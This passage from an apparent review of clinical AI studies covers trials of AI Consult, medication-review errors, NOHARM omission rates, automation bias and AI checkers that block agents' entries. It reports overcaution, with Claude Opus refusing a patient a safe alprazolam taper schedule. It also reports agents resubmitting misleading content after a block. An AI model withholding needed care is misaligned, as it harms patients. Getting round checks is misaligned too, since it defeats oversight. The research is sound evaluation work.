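One explanation is that the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Its designers planned to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which would be an enormous effect for on-screen advice. The paper attributes its limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

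Care at Penda may also have been too good to improve much. The company regularly audits its clinicians, and an earlier set of rules and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Even with that many errors, outcomes may have had little room to improve if most of the illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician prescribes. A child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic will usually recover, so correcting that prescription improves care without preventing a treatment failure. Other benefits, such as those from finding anaemia or high blood pressure, might take months to appear.

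Officers may not have used the advice enough, although they acted at least partly on more than three-quarters of the red alerts. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and in the 2025 study the effect on treatment became clear only after Penda started coaching. Some of the officers without the tool had also probably used it before, because the trial formed new groups from much the same workforce days after the earlier study ended. Anything those officers had already learned from AI Consult would make the two groups more alike.

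The least encouraging explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and the panel rated the record. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the result as better decisions, but the recorded plan may differ from the care the patient received.

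The trial's measures of specific decisions fit this explanation. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool (including no antibiotic where none was needed) and 46% without it. Officers started treatment for 17% of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure with the tool and 24% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each comparison involved only about 300 patients, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. One result suggests that prescribing did change. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. However, the researchers decided on the spending comparison after the trial, and the officers may have prescribed cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer.

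These explanations could be true together, and the trial can't distinguish between them. The explanation about notes should worry a hospital most, because a tool that improves only the record would look successful in any study that relies on the record.

### Medication reviews in England

AI Consult comments while the clinician works. The model that Normand and colleagues tested on patients' records had a harder task, because it had to find every important medication problem and propose a solution. The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, had no access to a drug database or guidelines. The reviewing clinician judged its answers for 277 patients.

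The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients. The model had flagged all 206 (100% sensitivity) and cleared 59 of the 71 patients without such problems (83.1% specificity). But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it also proposed a correct action in only 71 of those 121. Its answer was therefore fully correct for 34% of the patients with problems and, including the 59 it rightly cleared, for 130 of all 277 patients (46.9%).

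#### A generous test

The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably made agreement more likely. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had first flagged were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but patients it had first cleared were cleared again only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, they calculated that the model would repeat its first verdict in about 88% of cases. The clinician agreed with the model more often than that, in 95.7% of cases, probably because its answers had influenced the clinician's judgment.

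The study also chose patients so that problems were common, and 74% of the sample had one. If only 10% of patients had a problem, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 100 true alerts and about 152 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so most alerts would be false.

#### Five kinds of failure

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example of the model's advice |
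|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withhold methotrexate from a patient who also took an NSAID, without asking the specialist whether a serious disease might return |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of everyday practice | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to make up a dose of 3.75 mg |
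| False facts | 25 | Treat a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

False facts caused only 14% of the failures. A drug database like the one in PharmGraph-Auditor could correct the mistake about isosorbide mononitrate, but it wouldn't reveal why the 80-year-old woman had stopped her drugs.

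The instructions may have caused some of the overconfidence. They required specific actions that would resolve each problem and ruled out vague advice, including a referral that didn't state what needed to happen. A model allowed to answer "ask the rheumatologist first" might have done better with the methotrexate. But instructions alone are not a reliable fix, since the model mistook pairs of prescriptions for the same drug for errors even though the same prompt explained that doctors often combine them to reach the right dose.

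The reviewer judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. About 7.5% could have caused moderate harm. One, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. The model also did worse on more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, who probably need a review most.

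### Language models and pharmacists

A pharmacist is the obvious standard for a model that reviews prescriptions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 hospital pharmacists with 18 language models on the same 100 questions from textbooks for training clinical pharmacists. On questions with one correct answer, the pharmacists scored 83–90% on average, depending on their rank, and the best model, Grok-4, scored 94%. On questions with several correct answers, the pharmacists got 20–23% completely right, compared with 80% for the best model.

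The short-answer questions were closest to real work. Each gave a patient's details and a prescription, and the pharmacist or model had to identify the type of error and suggest a remedy. An answer that named the wrong type of error scored zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 0.43 out of 1, while the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.32 and the most junior 0.25. GPT-4o, the model inside AI Consult, scored 0.23, close to the bottom. In an earlier comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, pharmacists did far better than GPT-4 at reviewing prescriptions, averaging 9.90 to GPT-4's 5.23.

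The best models of mid-2025 did at least as well on textbook pharmacy as these pharmacists, who had two hours and no books. At work, however, pharmacists can look up a dose, read the laboratory results and phone the doctor. The models may also have been trained on some of the textbook material. Senior pharmacists did no better than junior ones on the questions with several answers, which suggests that those questions measured exam technique as much as skill at the job.

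### Would a stronger model change the result?

The failure rates from Penda and England describe older systems, since GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b are both well behind current models. A better model would probably give less unsafe advice and miss fewer of the errors that GPT-4o passed with a green tick. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study from Rwanda in which leading models scored 0.7–0.9 points above local clinicians on a five-point scale, using written cases from local practice. Models also scored higher than clinicians in its own results from Kenya.

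A stronger model would do less about the disappointing result for patients. OpenAI argued in 2025 that model quality was no longer the limiting factor. Treatment failures were too rare for a trial of 9,347 patients to detect a modest benefit, and a stronger model wouldn't change that. It also can't prevent a failure in someone who was going to recover anyway. It might even widen the gap between the care recorded in the notes and the care given, since officers could copy more convincing plans into the record. A stronger model is most likely to improve uptake, because clinicians may come to trust advice that is more often useful. Njeri found AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time, although seldom wrong. But the advice in GPT-4o's red alerts was already safe in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers fully followed only a fifth of those alerts.

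Any model also depends on what the clinician has typed. In three of the 12 safety reports from the 2025 study, AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the crucial detail or the patient had left before the visit was complete.

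## What goes wrong when an AI proposes the plan, and what can a check catch?

At Penda, clinicians write the plans and a model checks them for mistakes. When a model writes the plan, its most serious mistakes are usually omissions, such as a missing test or referral. A check of the proposed orders can't catch these omissions.

### Errors in AI-written advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured these mistakes with a benchmark, a standard set of cases for comparing AI systems. They have since added newer models, and the figures here come from the 2026 version. The cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in California, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The team built the benchmark in four steps:

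1. Physicians selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.
2. Specialists chose ten variations of each case that altered the description but not the correct advice. With the originals, this made 1,100 tasks.
3. Eight language models listed good and bad things a doctor might do in each case. After the team merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, or about 42 per case.
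4. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A plan should include actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower. The most serious errors were leaving out an action rated 9 and recommending one rated 1, and they counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

Other language models then matched each AI system's advice to the list of actions. In a test on 1,410 ratings, these models agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

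The main results cover 20 general language models and four medical AI tools that look up reference sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The medical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. Every system did worse on the variations, even though the right advice was the same.

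More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so the severe error rate for doing nothing shows that about 37 of every 100 cases must have included an action that was dangerous to leave out. If a model makes a severe omission in 8% of all cases, it misses a vital action in more than a fifth of the cases that have one.

The models also made errors of commission. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with the next infusion, but more slowly and with drugs to prevent a reaction. A check could catch Gemini's plan because the plan would lead to an order for a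 drug to which the patient had a recorded reaction.

The reported share of omissions may be too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grading was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked the question. The cases were also puzzling outpatient problems, so the error rates may not apply to hospital wards or simple visits.

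### Actions that nobody proposed

Suppose an AI system makes a single severe error in 10% of cases and none in the rest, and 80% of these errors are omissions. Then 8% of cases contain a severe omission and 2% contain a severe error of commission. A check that looks only at the proposed actions misses all the omissions. If it stops 90% of the commissions, they fall to 0.2% of cases, but 8.2% of cases still contain a severe error, and even a perfect check of the proposed actions would only reduce that to 8%.

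If the strict grading exaggerated the problem and only half of the errors are omissions, the same check would leave a severe error rate of 5.5% (5% omissions and 0.5% commissions). That is much better, but more than half of the severe errors would still get through.

One reply is that a checker can propose missing actions as well as inspect the ones in the plan. If it found 80% of the severe omissions, the picture would change:

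| Check | Severe omissions | Severe commissions | Cases with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Proposed actions only | 8% | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| Proposed and missing actions | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Omissions are hard to check because a plan with five actions might leave out dozens of others that a doctor could consider. Suppose the checker considers 40 absent actions per case, roughly the number on NOHARM's lists. In 100 cases it would consider 4,000, of which 8 are vital, and it finds 6.4 of those on average. If it also wrongly suggests 2% of the other 3,992, it makes about 80 unnecessary suggestions, and only 7% of its suggestions are vital. For half of them to be vital, it would have to avoid suggesting 99.84% of the actions that the patient doesn't need.

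These numbers are invented. Some of the 80 suggestions might be useful but not vital, while others would be needless scans or drugs. If the suggestions go to a doctor, they add to the alerts that clinicians already dismiss. Physicians in a randomised part of the NOHARM study often left a model's good suggestions out of their plans. If the suggestions go back to the AI system, no person has to read them, but an AI that accepted them all would add almost one unnecessary action per patient.

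A checker can avoid most of these false alarms by looking only for specific actions that should accompany an order, as the Indianapolis software for corollary orders did. But somebody has to know in advance which actions belong together. This kind of check wouldn't help the confused 80-year-old woman whose AI agent orders an antibiotic, because an antibiotic order gives no reason to look for the sleeping tablet she needs to stop.

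#### Checkers that overlook omissions

A language-model checker could consider the whole case, but it may miss omissions unless its instructions define them carefully. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios in which caution itself could harm the patient. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, she has ten days of tablets left, and she can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned her about this and suggested places to get a prescription, but it refused to give her a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave one when a psychiatrist appeared to be asking about the same problem.

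Two language models then graded the answers for harm from omissions, using the same reference answers. One followed a detailed protocol modelled on a doctor's chart review, and the other used a simpler scoring guide. The first found harmful omissions in 551 answers, and the second gave 477 of these (86.6%) a score of zero for omission harm.

Gringras blames the scoring guide for the mistake made by the model used as the second grader. The guide treats a refusal as a minor problem at most if it directs the patient to help she can use. The model itself doesn't seem to have been too weak, because two physicians who used the same guide on 100 answers agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. A more capable model with the same guide would therefore probably make the same mistake. The scenarios were designed to provoke refusals, so the 86.6% doesn't apply to ordinary consultations.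 Some of the omissions found under the stricter protocol may also be debatable.

### Models that review one another

A reviewing model can also rewrite the plan, adding missing actions as well as removing dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues tested this with three leading models in three arrangements. In self-review, a model revised its own advice. In a chain, one model revised another's advice. In the third, a final model combined plans that several models had written separately.

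The researchers scored advice lower when it included harmful actions or left out needed ones, and severe errors lowered the score more. Review didn't always raise the score, and the gains depended on a strong model being the final reviewer. A weak final reviewer can remove good advice or add bad advice. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a model reviewed advice from another company's model than when it reviewed its own. The gain is small, but it suggests that models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

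*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit with "councils" of four models. For each of 100 written eye cases, the four models answered separately, then reviewed and ranked all four answers without knowing which model wrote which. One of the models then wrote a final answer from the case, the answers and the reviews. For a council of leading models, 10.0% of the final answers were potentially harmful, compared with 22.5% of the answers from its members working alone.

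This comparison favours review more than NOHARM's does. Misaghi and colleagues compared the council with the average of its members, whereas Wu and colleagues compared their teams with the best single model. A hospital that already uses the best model would want to know how review compares with that model. Another language model also judged the harm in the eye cases, by comparing each answer with a written solution. A council needs nine model responses per case instead of one, which may be acceptable for a specialist's opinion but slow for every order on a busy ward.

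### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

NOHARM measures written advice. An experiment by Eminovic and colleagues at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, measured what AI agents did with checks placed between them and a medical record. The agents wrote radiology records and did not order tests or treatments, but a false record can lead to a wrong order. For example, if an agent records a tumour on the wrong side, a surgeon may operate on that side.

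The researchers created 48 fictional cases in which the agent had to record whether staff had communicated a finding, prepare the radiology section for a meeting about a cancer patient, or update the status of a recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, the hospital's own report placed a collapsed lung on the right, while a transfer letter placed it on the left. None of these documents contained hidden instructions to the agent, so the experiment tested ordinary confusion rather than an attack.

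Six agents, each running on a different model, attempted all 91 versions under three levels of checking. That made 1,638 attempts, or episodes. The levels were cumulative:

- **Permissions only.** The software checked that the agent was allowed to perform the action, that the entry had the right format and that it concerned a single patient.
- **Rules.** Eleven coded rules also checked, for example, that each cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. They rejected any claim about a status for which nobody had written a check.
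- **Rules and a language-model checker.** A model called Gemma-4-31B also compared the entry with all the documents the agent could open. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates and contradictions. It looked for omissions only when the agent reported that it had finished or forwarded its work.

Three radiologists had decided beforehand which entries were correct and how serious each typical mistake would be. A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect the patient's care. A program without any language model then scored the entries, with these average results across the six agents:

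| Checks | Episodes with a high-severity error | Without a misleading document | With a misleading document | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Rules and checker | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the high-severity errors, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone was less certain, ranging from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. The planned analyses of each agent were too imprecise to show a benefit for any one of them, so the conclusion depends on an average across agents that the researchers treated as exploratory.

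The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Even with the fewest checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made fewer errors than the average agent with all of them. Claude may have had some advantage because a related Claude model helped draft the cases, although the radiologists revised them.

#### Why the rules caught so little

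Hong and colleagues tested coded rules by counting violations of those same rules, and the rules eliminated all of them. At Charité, Eminovic and colleagues compared the entries with the radiologists' answers and found that rules prevented only about one in seven high-severity errors. The rules could confirm that a transfer letter existed and belonged to the patient, but not that it named the correct side of the body.

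The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes where one was present, and equally often whether or not they went on to make a high-severity error. The document was the cited source for 58% of the wrong statements, and requiring a source for every claim doesn't help when the source itself is wrong.

More than half of the high-severity errors (55%) arose when the agent reported the task as complete, for instance without having asked anyone to resolve a contradiction. Software can't detect a missing query while the agent is still working, so one way to catch omissions is to hold the agent's completion report and compare its work with a list of what should have happened. A hospital could similarly check a whole treatment plan when the doctor or agent declares it ready, in addition to checking each order.

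#### Unnecessary blocks

Most of the blocks stopped correct entries. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks (64%) were unnecessary, and half of those came from the rule that rejected any status claim without a defined check. With the language-model checker added, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The full set of checks prevented high-severity errors in about 34 of 546 episodes, or roughly one episode for every 12 unnecessary blocks.

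These blocks did little measurable harm in the experiment, because the agent received the reason and could try again. The share of tasks completed correctly rose slightly, although that could be due to chance. But in one episode, the checks blocked an agent's correct summary four times, and the agent then asked for clarification and finished without saving it. In a hospital, a person might have to handle that request.

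In 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block (24%), a high-severity error still remained at the end. Sometimes the agent deleted only the part that the software had rejected and resubmitted the misleading content. Researchers therefore need to look at the final record to measure whether a check works, because counting blocked dangerous actions would make these 41 episodes look like successes.

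#### A stronger checker

Gemma-4-31B is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The researchers replaced it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents to test whether a stronger model would do better. High-severity errors did not fall. The estimated change was an increase of 2.1 percentage points (confidence interval −4.3 to +8.4). The stronger checker blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for Gemma, and a similar share of its blocks were justified (28% compared with 32%).

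Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors involve misleading information that looks well supported, so a more capable checker has no better grounds for rejecting it. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it because it was a single run with two agents and the interval does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The stronger model also used instructions that the team had developed for the smaller one. It caused fewer interruptions without a detectable increase in errors, so it could still be the better choice.

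### Challenging a test before ordering it

An AI system that diagnoses patients also has to decide which tests to order, and each unnecessary test costs money and may cause harm. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe a Microsoft system that reviews its own test orders before placing them. In the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, one language model plays five doctors:

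- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

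The group then agrees on whether to question the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis. In one version, the software also estimates the cost of the proposed tests, and the group can cancel them before ordering them. Dr. Stewardship checks for errors of commission, while Dr. Challenger can also catch an omission by proposing a test nobody else has considered.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started each case with a few sentences about the patient, and a second language model revealed further findings only when the system asked a specific question or ordered a specific test. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. With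 the orchestrator, the same model first asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, and the total cost was $795.

Across all the cases, the orchestrator raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% and cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. The version with a budget was 79.9% accurate at about $2,400. Internal review therefore did more to avoid unnecessary tests than to improve the diagnosis. No version removed a single role, so these results can't show how much of the saving came from Dr. Stewardship.

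#### Newer models and ordinary emergencies

Microsoft published a larger evaluation in *Science* in October 2026, using the same journal cases and 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the orchestrator was 83.2% accurate on the journal cases and 80.3% on the emergency cases, while generalist doctors scored 36.1% and 46.8%. These figures compare a complete AI system with doctors. The value of the internal reviewers is clearer when the same model works with and without them, and the business site Inc. Russia reports those results:

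| Model | Journal cases, alone | Journal cases, with the orchestrator | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9%, about $8,400 per case | About 83%, roughly $3,000 cheaper | No clear gain in accuracy or cost |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87%, slightly cheaper | About 85% either way, at a similar cost |

The reviewers seem to help with rare and confusing diseases but add little in more typical emergencies. Errors in the reference diagnoses might hide part of the benefit. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If the recorded diagnosis is also wrong in some of the remaining cases, a system could be marked wrong for a correct diagnosis.

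Neither set of cases is a good test of whether the system avoids unnecessary testing. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. In the emergency cases, the hospital admitted every patient. A doctor in a clinic mostly sees people with minor problems, and a reviewer that vetoes needless tests would have the most tests to veto there. The cost estimates also leave out the discomfort, waiting and risks of a test.

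The savings also depend on the underlying model. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, ran the orchestrator on three other models. With DeepSeek-V3, the tests cost an average of $2,460 on one set of cases, compared with $1,062 when the model had ordinary instructions. The diagnoses improved, but the cost reviewer evidently didn't control spending. With the smaller Llama-3.3, the diagnoses got much worse. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than Microsoft to make the orchestrator perform well.

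Their own method takes the decision about value away from the language model. Software stores links between diseases, symptoms and tests, and ranks each possible test with a fixed formula. In simplified form:

priority = value of the findings the test could confirm ÷ (1 + cost × invasiveness)

Suppose an ultrasound has a value of 6 and scores 1 for both cost and invasiveness, while a CT scan has a value of 10 and scores 3 for both. The ultrasound gets a priority of 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the CT scan gets 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so the software ranks the ultrasound first. With DeepSeek-V3, this method cost $537 per case. But the formula has no term for the danger of missing a disease. For a man who may have a tear in his aorta, the CT scan could be the right choice even if the formula ranks it lower.

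All these studies judge the choice of tests mainly by cost and by whether the system reaches the right diagnosis. A system can name the disease correctly and still leave out tests that the patient needs. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scored diagnosis separately from completion of the required clinical actions, using 31 models and 333 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but scored only 44.1% for completing the required actions. The averages across all models were 73.6% and 27.9%. Vetoing low-value tests can't fill such gaps and might widen them. A reviewer like Dr. Challenger could help, but its instructions would have to cover the tests a patient needs for safe treatment as well as those that could disprove the diagnosis.

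## Can a clinician's approval serve as the last check?

When an AI system plans a patient's care, the usual safeguard is a clinician's approval. If an AI recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on warfarin, the doctor's signature would protect her only if the doctor noticed the problem and acted on it.

### What approval requires

The doctor needs time, the relevant facts, enough knowledge to disagree and a practical way to refuse in order to judge the plan properly. But saving time is one of the main reasons for using an AI. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They didn't report saving significant time, because they were still responsible for the content and had to verify all of it. The study is tiny, but a doctor who approves plans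 much faster than she could write them is probably skipping some checks.

The doctor also needs facts that the AI hasn't filtered. If its summary omits that the patient takes warfarin, the antibiotic it proposes for a urinary infection can look sensible, and she can find the mistake only by checking the record or asking the patient. She may also lack the knowledge to disagree, especially if she consulted the AI because the case was outside her field.

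A doctor who rejects an AI's plan also has to explain what is wrong with it and then check the replacement. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what happened after an AI made its first error in a series of clinical decisions. Without intervention, the AI had resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 24% of cases. A bare rejection did little better, at 16–32% across three sets of cases, while a structured correction resolved 67–79%. But new, potentially harmful problems followed 28–33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16–25% of the bare rejections.

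### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Clinicians may accept an AI's mistakes even though they override most alerts, because overriding an alert and approving an AI's plan both leave the order on the screen unchanged and are usually the quickest way to move on to the next patient.

The problem predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

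*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists using a real product with that many errors might soon stop trusting it, so these figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

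However, feedback may not correct the bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The two groups responded equally to treatment, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results.

#### Errors in drafted messages

An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, tested something close to routine approval. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. They could edit each reply before sending it. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. All but one of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical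 Economics.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the physicians missed most omissions and most factual errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is mildly encouraging because most of the severe errors in AI-written advice are omissions.

#### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, and gave the rest unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the advice.

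Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. Even a physician who spotted every planted error would have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. The trial shows that wrong advice is much worse than right advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

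*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation in Spain in which 13 family physicians carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI ran in every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Much of what looked like deference was therefore physicians and software making the same mistake independently. The remaining difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

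The AI still helped overall in the Spanish study. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and in 62.3% without it. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the system, and the physicians in the comparison group couldn't look anything up.

#### How the advice looks

How often physicians follow wrong advice also depends on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis from a language model in 25–31% of cases when it gave its standard answer. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 63–80% of cases. The list apparently made the advice more persuasive.

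Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer 23 times out of 25 if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but only 8 times out of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study can't show that the citations caused the change, because physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have judged its citations more generously.

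Explaining the AI's advice doesn't reliably keep clinicians from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A warning beside the advice seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning could backfire if all three models missed the same error, because the physician would see a reassuring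 light beside bad advice.

#### Lower rates of harm

Some studies report far less automation bias, partly because they count it differently. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists reached harmful conclusions by adopting a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The rate was low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. The pathologists adopted about one in ten of those errors.

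*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly reports automation bias in about 7% of 560 AI-supported assessments of tissue samples. The medical experts switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold only 67 times, but 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians who had the chatbot did not simply copy its assessments, but it doesn't show how they would respond if the chatbot made a serious mistake.

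### Good advice that doctors leave out

Doctors can also make a plan worse by rejecting good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested this with the cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine, and each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians could use the internet and medical references but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use any resource, including AI, for the other two. The researchers varied the order and scored all 606 plans the same way as the AI systems' advice.

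Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm without it, but still below many AI systems working alone. Some never used the AI they had. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

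The strict scoring may exaggerate how much both the physicians and the AI systems left out. Physicians might also get no credit for a good idea if none of the language models that drew up the list of actions had proposed it. These problems could help explain why physicians scored below the AI systems, but they matter less when comparing physicians with and without AI.

Earlier trials found a similar gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which AI help raised physicians' scores,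 but not clearly above the AI's own.

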